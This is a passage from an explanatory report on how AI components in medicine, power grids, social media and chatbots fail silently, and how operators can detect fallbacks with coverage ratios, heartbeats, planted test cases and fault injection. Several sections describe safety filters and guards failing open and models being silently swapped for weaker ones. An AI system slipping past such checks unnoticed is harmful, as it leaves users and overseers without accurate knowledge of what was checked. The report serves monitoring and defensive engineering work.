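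A larger Thai study that ended in March 2020, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, referred 31.5% of its 7,651 patients. That figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and unreadable photographs, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph.

Rejection rates still vary widely. The scoping review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) found that 3% to 24% of images were unreadable in several studies of working systems. If every patient in Thailand had one screening, each specialist would have 675 extra examinations at a 3% rate and 5,400 at a 24% rate.

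In another study in the review, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%, so more than half of the images the AI rejected must have been readable to a person. A clinic could send rejected images to a human grader first, and call in only the patients whose images the grader can't read either. In the same study, the AI classed 41% of cases as needing referral, compared with 24% for manual diagnosis.

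Referral also protects only the patients who attend. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. If half of the referred patients never attend, a policy designed to fail closed still leaves them unchecked, and they may not realise it.

A medical AI that rejects fewer images isn't necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes screening at a public clinic in Moga, India, where human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable. The AI rejected four of these and gave results for the other 46, including all 21 that had cataracts. A policy for handling missing results would not have applied to those 46 eyes.

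Published accuracy figures often omit cases where the AI returned no result. According to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), an earlier review of AI eye screening in low- and middle-income countries found nearly 31 studies that had left unreadable images out of their results. A clinic that relies on such a study may plan for too few specialist appointments.

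### Doctors who have got used to the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video. If it fails partway through, the patient is already on the table, so the doctor has to continue without it. How well this fallback works depends on how well the doctor can still find adenomas without AI.

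*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. Once the AI was introduced, the date determined whether it was on or off. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

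The comparison wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired, hurried doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

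Another result in the study gives the critics some support. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads or different patients could explain why detection fell both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost. If they are right, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have also got used to it.

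*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then to 36.3% without it. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

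The Polish study is closer to what happens in an outage, because its doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had months to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, but that would do little for patients who have colonoscopies when an outage begins. Neither study tested a sudden failure, since even the Polish doctors' AI-free days were scheduled.

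The evidence that medical AI causes skill loss is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. In a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommended that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. Separate measurement takes few resources and would show whether a hospital has a problem. Practice on real patients could lose more detections than it preserves. Suppose the AI is down 1% of the time, and during outages doctors find adenomas in 6 fewer patients per hundred than they once did. The average loss across all patients is 0.06 per hundred. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which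 AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, turning the AI off one day in ten would lose detections in 0.8 patients per hundred, more than ten times as many.

The calculation changes if the AI's real benefit is smaller, and many observational studies have found no benefit. Doctors with good unaided skills may also catch growths that the AI misses even when it is working. Simulation avoids the harm to patients, so it seems the better place to start.

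### Bringing back the second reader

When AI cuts the reading workload by a share *r*, going back to the old method multiplies the workload by 1/(1 − *r*). MASAI's AI group needed 61,248 readings, compared with 109,692 in the standard group, a cut of 44.2%. Restoring double reading would take about 1.8 times as many readings. For Denmark's national screening programme, where *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports a 33.5% cut, the factor is 1.5.

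Even with enough radiologists, the fallback would probably find fewer cancers. The table uses MASAI's results for the first two methods. The row for a single reader without AI is only a rough estimate, because it takes the double-reading rate and subtracts the 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women that double reading adds in a pooled analysis cited by Lång and colleagues.

| Method | Readings per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
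|---|---|---|
| AI with one or two readers | 1,155 | 6.4 |
| Two readers, no AI | 2,075 | 5.0 |
| One reader, no AI | About 1,000 | About 4.6 |

On these figures, losing the AI matters more than losing the second reader. For a short outage, it may be best to hold the mammograms until the AI returns. Reading a mammogram a week late is usually less of a concern than missing a cancer until the next screening, 18 months or two years later. But the benefit of the AI may be smaller than the table suggests. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance.

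Holding every case becomes impractical as the outage continues. Suppose a clinic has only enough radiologists for AI-supported reading. Without the AI, they can double-read 56% of new mammograms, and the other 44% wait. After four weeks, the backlog equals nearly 1.8 weeks of normal work, which would take about 18 weeks to clear with 10% spare capacity. The clinic could instead have one radiologist read each mammogram during the outage, then run the AI on the stored images when it is working again and re-examine the 10% with the highest scores. Women would get a provisional answer sooner, but some would later learn that it was wrong.

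The extra reading is a small part of most breast radiologists' work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that all double reading in Norway's national programme takes 6.5 person-years annually, or 9% of the working time at its breast centres. If Norway had cut reading by about as much as MASAI did, each week of outage would add about ten working days of reading in total across 16 centres. Radiologists could postpone other tasks to make time for it. That would be harder at the smallest centres, since reading takes 21% of the time at one with only two posts, and at any centre that had used the savings to leave posts empty.

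MASAI's fallback operated under conditions that ordinary clinics may lack. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI, so they kept practising both methods. The trial also already had enough staff to double-read half of all mammograms. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. A clinic that trains its new staff entirely with AI might have enough people to cover an outage, but few who have read a full list without AI.

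## How have silent fallbacks hidden failures?

Backup staff can help only if someone notices that the AI has stopped working. In several well-documented failures, nobody noticed for hours, months or years because the failed component gave the same signal as a working one with nothing to report. Two of the clearest cases involved ordinary software in an Ohio control room and a Boston hospital.

### The control room without alarms

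On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit some 50 million customers in the United States and Ontario (Fonseca, 2004, *IT Role Cited in Blackout*). It began on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on software to sound an alarm when a line or other equipment had a problem. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the software stalled on a single alarm just after 14:14. New data piled up behind that alarm, and the software issued no further alarms.

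The rest of the control system still collected correct readings, so the operators could have checked their screens one by one. They saw no reason to, because a quiet alarm system normally meant the grid was fine. Utilities can set up an alarm that warns them when the alarm system itself fails, but FirstEnergy hadn't, so the control room failed open even though no one had chosen that design.

At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still frozen after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. When the IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, its startup checks showed every expected process running. The alarm program was still frozen, and the IT staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms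 were coming in.

While both servers were down, the pens on some of the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and this went unnoticed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the IT staff that alarms were missing. They discussed restarting the whole control system, which later turned out to be the only fix. A restart would have been much less risky an hour earlier, but the grid was now so precarious that the operators didn't want to lose their remaining tools during one.

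MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, had a second safeguard, a computer model that checked for dangerous conditions and normally ran every five minutes. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix a problem, forgot to turn them back on, and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but missing data about another line kept the model from working properly. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to cascade.

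The harm from the blackout is well documented, but the alarm failure's contribution to it is less clear. Trees caused the three line failures, and after a power plant shut down at 13:31, FirstEnergy didn't check whether its network could survive another loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded the company could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. To do that in time, the operators would have needed to know how bad things were.

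*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability council NERC, partly blames the operators for not recognising the failure when no new alarms arrived. The task force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, also faults the company for having no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked.

### Hospital reminders that stopped for years

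At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the medical records software reminded doctors to order certain tests. One reminder covered amiodarone, a heart drug that often affects the thyroid. If a patient had taken it for at least a year without a recent thyroid test, the software suggested one.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that this reminder had been partly broken for more than three years. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and still triggered reminders, while new patients didn't. The fault had no effect in its first year, because no new patient had taken the drug for long enough to need a reminder. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones.

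Wright discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the reminder and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed it the next day. The team estimated that 9,774 of an expected 33,293 reminders, about 29%, were missing.

The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active reminders appeared, and found a worse case. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires doctors to do regularly, had stopped for 850 days. Someone had apparently added gender and smoking conditions to the rule by mistake and left their values blank. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so no child qualified. About 177,000 reminders, or 208 a day, never appeared.

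By the time the team found this fault, someone had already removed it. The official change log recorded neither the edit that introduced the fault nor the one that removed it, and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened. Doctors had little chance of noticing the missing reminders, because a child who has already had the test doesn't trigger one either.

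Two other faults at the hospital had the opposite effect, and users reported both almost immediately. A software upgrade produced about 859,000 unwanted reminders, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram. Separately, a drug classification service began returning an empty list of antiplatelet drugs, a group that includes aspirin. A rule that recommended these drugs to heart patients who weren't taking one then applied to every heart patient. The same empty list would have silenced a rule for patients who *were* taking an antiplatelet drug.

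Such faults are probably common. In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and nine from ongoing system testing. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every fault before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

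The survey's sample was small and unrepresentative, and people with faults to report may have been more likely to reply. But the survey may have missed many silent faults, since users rarely report a reminder that doesn't appear. A later study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar patterns in other organisations and record systems.

Nobody has shown how many patients the missing reminders harmed. The software could show several reminders for one patient, so the number of children who missed one was far lower than 177,000. Many doctors may also have ordered the test without a reminder.

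### Facebook's missing demotions

Facebook's ranking system shows some posts to fewer people, including posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation. In October 2021, Facebook engineers saw a surge of such posts in the News Feed. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) reports that the system had stopped limiting their reach, and their views rose by as much as 30%.

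The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an internal report, according to which as much as half of all News Feed views were exposed to potential "integrity risks", though this doesn't mean half of the posts people saw were harmful. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years. When the engineers saw the surge, they couldn't find its cause. It faded after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the ranking problem on 11 March 2022. An intermittent fault like this is easy to mistake for a change in what people are posting. Readers couldn't detect it either, because nothing on a post shows that it should have ranked lower.

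The public learned of the fault only at the end of March, through the leaked report. Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but described its effects as small. Search Engine Land's *Facebook confirms ‘massive ranking failure’* reports that Meta detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, reports that Meta also said the bug had no meaningful long-term impact.

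Both accounts could be true, because a six-month average can hide a large jump on a few days. But an average is a poor measure of how widely a single false post spread on one of those days, and Meta hasn't published figures that would resolve the question.

### The day GPT-5 lost its router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT, called the autoswitcher, that chose which version of the model answered each question. The router broke on launch day. Chief executive Sam Altman said the next day that it had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

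ChatGPT still gave answers, so something must have replaced the router's choice, but Altman didn't say what. Most likely, a faster, weaker model handled questions that should have gone to a stronger one. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reports that the router kept choosing weaker versions just after launch unless users added phrases such as "think harder", but it doesn't establish that this was part of the same fault.

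A fallback to a weaker model is hard to spot because the weaker model handles most requests well. Suppose 20% of questions need the stronger model, which gets 90% of them right, while the weaker one gets 60%. Both get 95% of the easier questions right. If the weaker model answers everything, the error rate doubles from 6% to 12%, but every user still gets a reply. A monitor that counts failed requests shows no problem, and neither does a test with an easy question.

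On launch day, users had no earlier experience of GPT-5 to compare it with, so many could reasonably conclude that the new model was bad. The known harm is mostly disappointment and criticism, and OpenAI hasn't published a count of wrong answers. In a list of changes that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

### Claude on the wrong servers

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first appeared on 5 August and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. Nothing had gone down, so this wasn't a fallback, but the misrouted requests came back with worse answers.

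According to Anthropic's postmortem, the bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sharply increased that share. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a discussion thread that quotes Anthropic's account, reports that it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Google's cloud service, which also offers Claude, misrouted less than 0.0004% of requests.

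The errors affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even at the initial error rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of this if the errors were random. But most of that person's other messages would have received normal answers, and the bad answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

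The other two bugs came from software releases on 25 and 26 August. Because the three bugs overlapped, some users reported different symptoms at different times and others noticed nothing. According to Anthropic's status page, the first bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September (Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September (*Model output quality*, 2025).

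Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem users were describing. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes a passage that gives one reason, which is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent writes a bad line, runs a test and corrects it, an evaluation that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user waits longer and may lose confidence in the agent.

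The small share of affected requests would also have made the problem hard to measure. Suppose Claude normally fails 10% of test tasks and fails 20% on the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 10.08%. An evaluation would need about 560,000 tasks for that difference to equal two standard errors, even if the normal rate were known exactly. With 16% misrouted, the failure rate would be 11.6%, and about 1,400 tasks would be enough. An evaluation that ran only on servers the bug didn't affect would miss the problem however many tasks it included.

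Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it meant that engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. Nobody has published an estimate of the damage, such as how much faulty code people accepted.

### Changes that slipped through in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

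| Change | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside Claude Code and later added notices about how to change the setting, but most users kept the new default. Some still complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. People who are told about a weaker setting may not connect it with the bad answers they get weeks later.

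The second change was meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it removed reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made earlier decisions. The bug went undetected in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the company's attempts to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

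The third change passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. In all three cases, user reports led Anthropic to the problem. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and its account is consistent with that, but users who see only worse answers can't tell whether the cause is a bug or deliberate cost-cutting.

### The model that users didn't choose

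In February 2026, a Codex user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that the older GPT-5.2 had produced a response. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user complained that the switch happened again even after they had completed OpenAI's identity check for cybersecurity work.

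This substitution seems to have been deliberate. In OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a poster quoted what appears to be a company statement that automated checks for risky cybersecurity activity were rerouting some users. According to the statement, OpenAI planned to add notifications, which suggests that rerouting began before the notices were ready. The poster also complained that the checks flagged legitimate users.

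Sending a suspicious request to a less capable model is a sensible compromise between answering normally and refusing. However, an honest user who doesn't know about the switch may spend hours blaming their instructions or code. The logs contained the right model name, but few people read them. How many people the switch affected, and for how long, remains unknown.

OpenAI has since made some of these decisions more visible. Its help page says that users of certain models may now see a message that their request needs extra safety checks, with the option of using a faster, possibly less capable model. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, when the company revokes a developer's access to certain models over suspicious cybersecurity activity, requests return an error named `cyber_policy`. The error interrupts the developer's program, but it is easy to distinguish from a normal answer.

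Usage limits can also cause a switch to another model. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, says that ChatGPT switched subscribers on two plans from GPT-5.5 to a "mini" model after 160 messages in three hours, without notifying them or changing the model label. Vaughan cites OpenAI's documentation for the switch. If this account is right, OpenAI disclosed the policy but didn't tell users when it switched their model.

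Other reports are weaker evidence. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, Codex users describe charges or activity from models they hadn't selected. That could be an undisclosed substitution, but a product might also use a small model for side jobs such as summarising a conversation. One user tried to identify the model by asking for its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini gave the same date, so the test couldn't show which was answering.

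### Which of these were fallbacks?

Several of these cases weren't true fallbacks, because no component had gone down or no substitute took over.

| Case | What took over | Type |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's alarm server | A backup server with the same stalled program | Fallback |
| FirstEnergy's alarms | Nothing | Failed open |
| Hospital reminders | Nothing | Failed open |
| Facebook's demotions | Apparently nothing | Probably failed open |
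| GPT-5's router | An unidentified default | Probably a fallback |
| ChatGPT's message limit, if Vaughan is right | A smaller model | Fallback |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Deliberate substitution |
| Claude on the wrong servers | Nothing had gone down | Degradation |
| Claude Code in 2026 | Nothing had gone down | Degradation |

Facebook's case is uncertain because Meta has described the cause only as a software bug. News reports said the system "boosted" harmful posts, but those posts would also have gained views if the system had only stopped demoting them.

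A fallback is much easier to detect than a degradation because code triggers it, and that code can also write a log entry, change a label or alert someone. A degradation has no such step in the code, so the only way to find it is to examine the answers.

### How much silence can tell

Silence is good evidence that a component has failed only if a working one would probably have given a signal by then. If a broken component is always silent, then by Bayes' rule each silent period raises the odds that it is broken by a factor of 1/p, where p is the chance that a working component would be silent for that period.

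If 70% of two-year-olds' charts don't need a lead reminder, a doctor who opens one chart and sees no reminder should raise the odds of a fault by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Ten such charts would raise the odds by a factor of 35, but a doctor who sees those children over several weeks probably isn't counting. Across the whole hospital, about 208 reminders were missing every day, so a single day without any would have been almost conclusive evidence of a fault. That evidence was available from the start, but only in the hospital-wide total, which nobody checked.

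FirstEnergy's operators had less evidence of a fault at first. If the alarm software stalled on one afternoon in 1,000 and normally gave six alarms an hour at random times, a working system would have had a 5% chance of staying silent for half an hour. The probability of a stall after that half hour would have been only about 2%, rising to about 87% after 88 minutes of silence. The alarms had failed before, so the operators had some reason to suspect a fault even sooner.

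AEP's phone call was much stronger evidence than the missing alarm. A working alarm system should have recorded the line problem that AEP reported, so either the caller was wrong or the alarm system was not working. The operator assumed the caller was wrong, in effect treating the missing alarm as proof that nothing had happened, when the call was a reason to doubt the alarm system.

An AI model that gives worse answers is harder to catch because it still responds, and even a model that works properly makes mistakes and gets complaints. Anthropic said the early reports in 2026 were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Cloudflare's bot score of zero was easier to notice because it blocked real visitors.

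In some of these cases, a clear signal existed but didn't reach the people who needed it. FirstEnergy's servers paged the IT staff but not the operators. Codex recorded the substitute model's name in a log that most users never open. At the Boston hospital, Wright's team was surprised to find that doctors and other users often knew about faulty reminders, while the software developers and the people in charge of patient safety mostly didn't.

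## How can operators detect a fallback and test the failure path?

Operators can detect a fallback by recording whether each check ran and tracking how often it didn't. They can test the failure path by breaking the AI component on purpose and observing what the host system does. Ordinary error monitoring misses many fallbacks because fallbacks are meant to keep users from seeing errors.

### An alarm that never fires

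A chatbot handles a million requests a day, and its content filter fails open if it takes longer than two seconds. After an update, the filter slows down on long documents, and its timeouts rise from 0.05% to 0.5% of requests. The chatbot normally returns errors on 0.2% of requests, and an alarm goes off at 1%.

The 5,000 requests that go unchecked each day all get normal answers, so the error rate stays at 0.2%. Even if engineers count every filter timeout as an error, the total is only 0.7%, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

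The table shows what operators could learn from other measurements. A heartbeat is a regular message that a program sends to show it is running. A planted case is a test request with a known answer. In this example, it is a harmful prompt that the filter should block.

| Measurement | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that return an error | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Heartbeat | Arrives | Arrives |
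| Short planted case | Blocked | Blocked |
| Long planted case | Blocked | Gets through |
| Requests with a verdict | 99.95% | 99.5% |
| Filter timeouts in five minutes | About 2 | About 17 |

An alarm triggered by ten timeouts in five minutes would have about a 98% chance of catching this fault in the first five minutes. If timeouts are independent, it would go off by chance about once in eight months. Operators should also break the timeout rate down by type of request, because a rate of 0.5% across all traffic could mean that every long document is timing out.

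### Approved, blocked or not checked

A third value, "not checked", distinguishes requests that passed a guard from requests that the guard did not check. It should be the starting value, so that the record is still accurate if a crash prevents the check.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a service that decides whether AI agents may use their tools. If the service loses access to data such as an agent's recent call count, it can still make decisions for some agents, but it records the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of passed. If the service does not respond and the agent's policy is to fail open, the client program saves a "gap marker" to disk before the action runs.

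When a request goes through several checks, the overall result can hide one check's failure. API7's AI gateway documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, describes an input check that fails open and an output check that then blocks the answer. The request counts as blocked, but the model provider has already received an unscreened prompt. Operators therefore need each check's result as well as the overall one. People who rely on the check also need to see the "not checked" label on their screens, or only the engineers will know that the check did not run.

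### Items checked and items processed

Operators can calculate a coverage ratio by dividing the number of items checked by the number processed. Unlike a count of timeouts, this ratio reveals requests that never reached the guard. For example, API7's gateway doesn't screen file uploads, even if an operator has set every guard to fail closed, and the usage records for uploads leave the guard fields empty. An alarm on failures doesn't go off because no check has failed, but the coverage ratio for uploads is zero.

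The two counts should come from different programs. If the guard supplies both, a request that bypasses it is missing from both. Matching individual request IDs is safer than comparing totals, because totals still match when ten records are missing and ten others are duplicated.

Shaw matched requests this way while injecting 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes and full storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision a client received had exactly one record. Shaw also tested whether the method could detect a loss by making the database confirm each record before saving it to disk, then crashing the database. The comparison found seven lost decisions in five runs. The records' tamper check did not detect the losses, because a chain of records is still valid after losing its newest entries. The experiments ran on one laptop, so they show that the method works but not how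 often larger systems lose records.

Counts can also help catch invalid tests. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, describes a check that the agent's tool list contains at least one tool. Without this check, if the list failed to load, the agent would be unable to do anything and the test would record a run without damage.

### Heartbeats and planted cases

Heartbeats reveal crashes and lost connections quickly. If a filter sends one every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of them, an alarm on each missing heartbeat would produce about 86 false alarms a day. An alarm on three missing in a row would produce about one every four months if the losses are independent. It would still detect a crash in about half a minute.

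The code that does the work should send the heartbeat, because a separate process can keep sending it after that code has frozen. At FirstEnergy, the server's checks showed the alarm program running when it was frozen.

A heartbeat can also control permission to operate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, argues that when a protection system fails, an operation that needs it should not silently keep its permission to run. Software can do this by letting permission expire unless a heartbeat renews it, much as a track circuit shows danger when its current stops. However, a network fault that only delays heartbeats can then stop the work.

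Planted cases test more than heartbeats do, because the model has to give the right answer and the host system has to read it correctly. Some planted cases should be harmless, to detect a filter that blocks everything. Partial faults take longer to find. If 5% of a filter's servers are broken and one planted case a minute goes to a random server, the chance of having reached a broken one is 95% after about an hour. A fault that affects a random 0.5% of requests takes about ten hours to find with the same probability.

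Planted cases can also make a check look better than it is. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested an AI audit for outdated statements in a set of documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the 20 planted errors on average, but only about 50% of the 47 real ones. Many of the planted errors directly contradicted another file, which made them easier to spot. Operators can reduce this problem by testing with real cases that the guard once missed.

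### Separate counts for separate causes

Timeouts often point to overload or a network fault, while malformed output may follow a change to the model or its instructions. A rise in policy blocks could mean an attack or an overly strict rule. A combined count can hide these changes. If timeouts fall from 0.4% to 0.1% while malformed outputs rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, their total stays at 0.5%.

Separate counts of outage blocks and policy blocks matter most for a guard that fails closed, because an outage can look like a surge in forbidden requests. API7's gateway labels both kinds "blocked" in its latency statistics, but the `error_type` label gives the cause of an outage and is "none" for an ordinary policy block.

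Airbnb's customer support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month, logs what triggered each fallback. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assistant uses one model to choose what to do and a smaller one to write the reply. If the first model takes too many steps, makes an invalid tool call or receives inconsistent information, the assistant falls back to a cautious reply based on the information it already has. Airbnb separates infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action to offer, because different people need to fix them.

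### When the health check and the user disagree

In 2017, Peng Huang, Chuanxiong Guo and colleagues described "gray failures", partial faults that a cloud system's monitoring often misses. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists examples from their work, including slow performance, memory leaks and random loss of network data. In *Gray Failure* (2024), a talk about Microsoft's cloud, Li and Huang call the key feature "differential observability", meaning that failure detectors may not notice a problem that affects applications. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service that responds normally to test requests from inside its data centre, while users outside have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall.

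A slow AI guard can have a gray failure. A filter that takes 2.5 seconds to approve a request records a success, but a host system with a two-second deadline has already gone ahead without the verdict. In Shaw's fault experiments, 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, arrived after the client software's usual deadline, and the service recorded them like any other decisions. The host system should therefore keep its own record of whether it had a verdict when it acted.

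Planted test cases should also take the same route as users' requests and include inputs of similar length. A health check that sends only the word "hello" from a neighboring server would miss failures caused by a firewall on the users' route or by long documents.

### Error handlers that nobody ran

The best evidence that failure paths go untested comes from ordinary software. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen serious failures in five systems that store or process data across many servers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, compared with 25% of the less severe ones, the software detected an error it should have survived but handled it wrongly.

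Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the fault in 58% of the catastrophic cases:

- In 25%, the code ignored the error or only logged it.
- In 8%, it shut down the whole system because it treated too many kinds of error as fatal.
- In 2%, it contained a note such as "TODO" where a programmer had left the work unfinished. One of these brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
- In 23%, it was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.

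Code that ignores an error often lets a system keep running, and code that treats every error as fatal stops it, so programmers had accidentally chosen both behaviors. Some had left error handlers empty because they believed the error could never happen, and Yuan and colleagues found five empty handlers in their own tool for detecting them.

The 58% figure comes from only 48 catastrophic failures, so it has a sampling error of about 14 percentage points either way, and 21 of the 48 came from one database, HBase. The study's sample also leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, so it can't show what share of error handlers are faulty. None of the five systems was an AI product, but the code that catches an AI component's timeout is ordinary error-handling code, so it likely has the same mistakes.

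There seems to be no direct replication, but related studies have similar findings. *Why iCloud Fails* (2026) cites a University of Waterloo study of 136 failures in 25 systems, all caused by faults that cut some servers off from others. In 90% of these failures, the system gave no alert, log entry or error message. Yuan and colleagues found explicit error messages in 76% of their cases, but they studied a wider range of faults. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) cites earlier research showing that cloud systems tend to keep running at the risk of incorrect results. Exact percentages from such research deserve some caution because *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (2022) reviewed 52 software failure studies and identified eight recurring flaws in their methods.

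### Breaking an AI component on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. Yuan and colleagues doubted that injecting random faults would reveal most of the bugs they studied in five systems, because Hadoop, which includes two of those systems, already had a tool for injecting errors. They recommended starting from each error handler and writing a test that reaches it.

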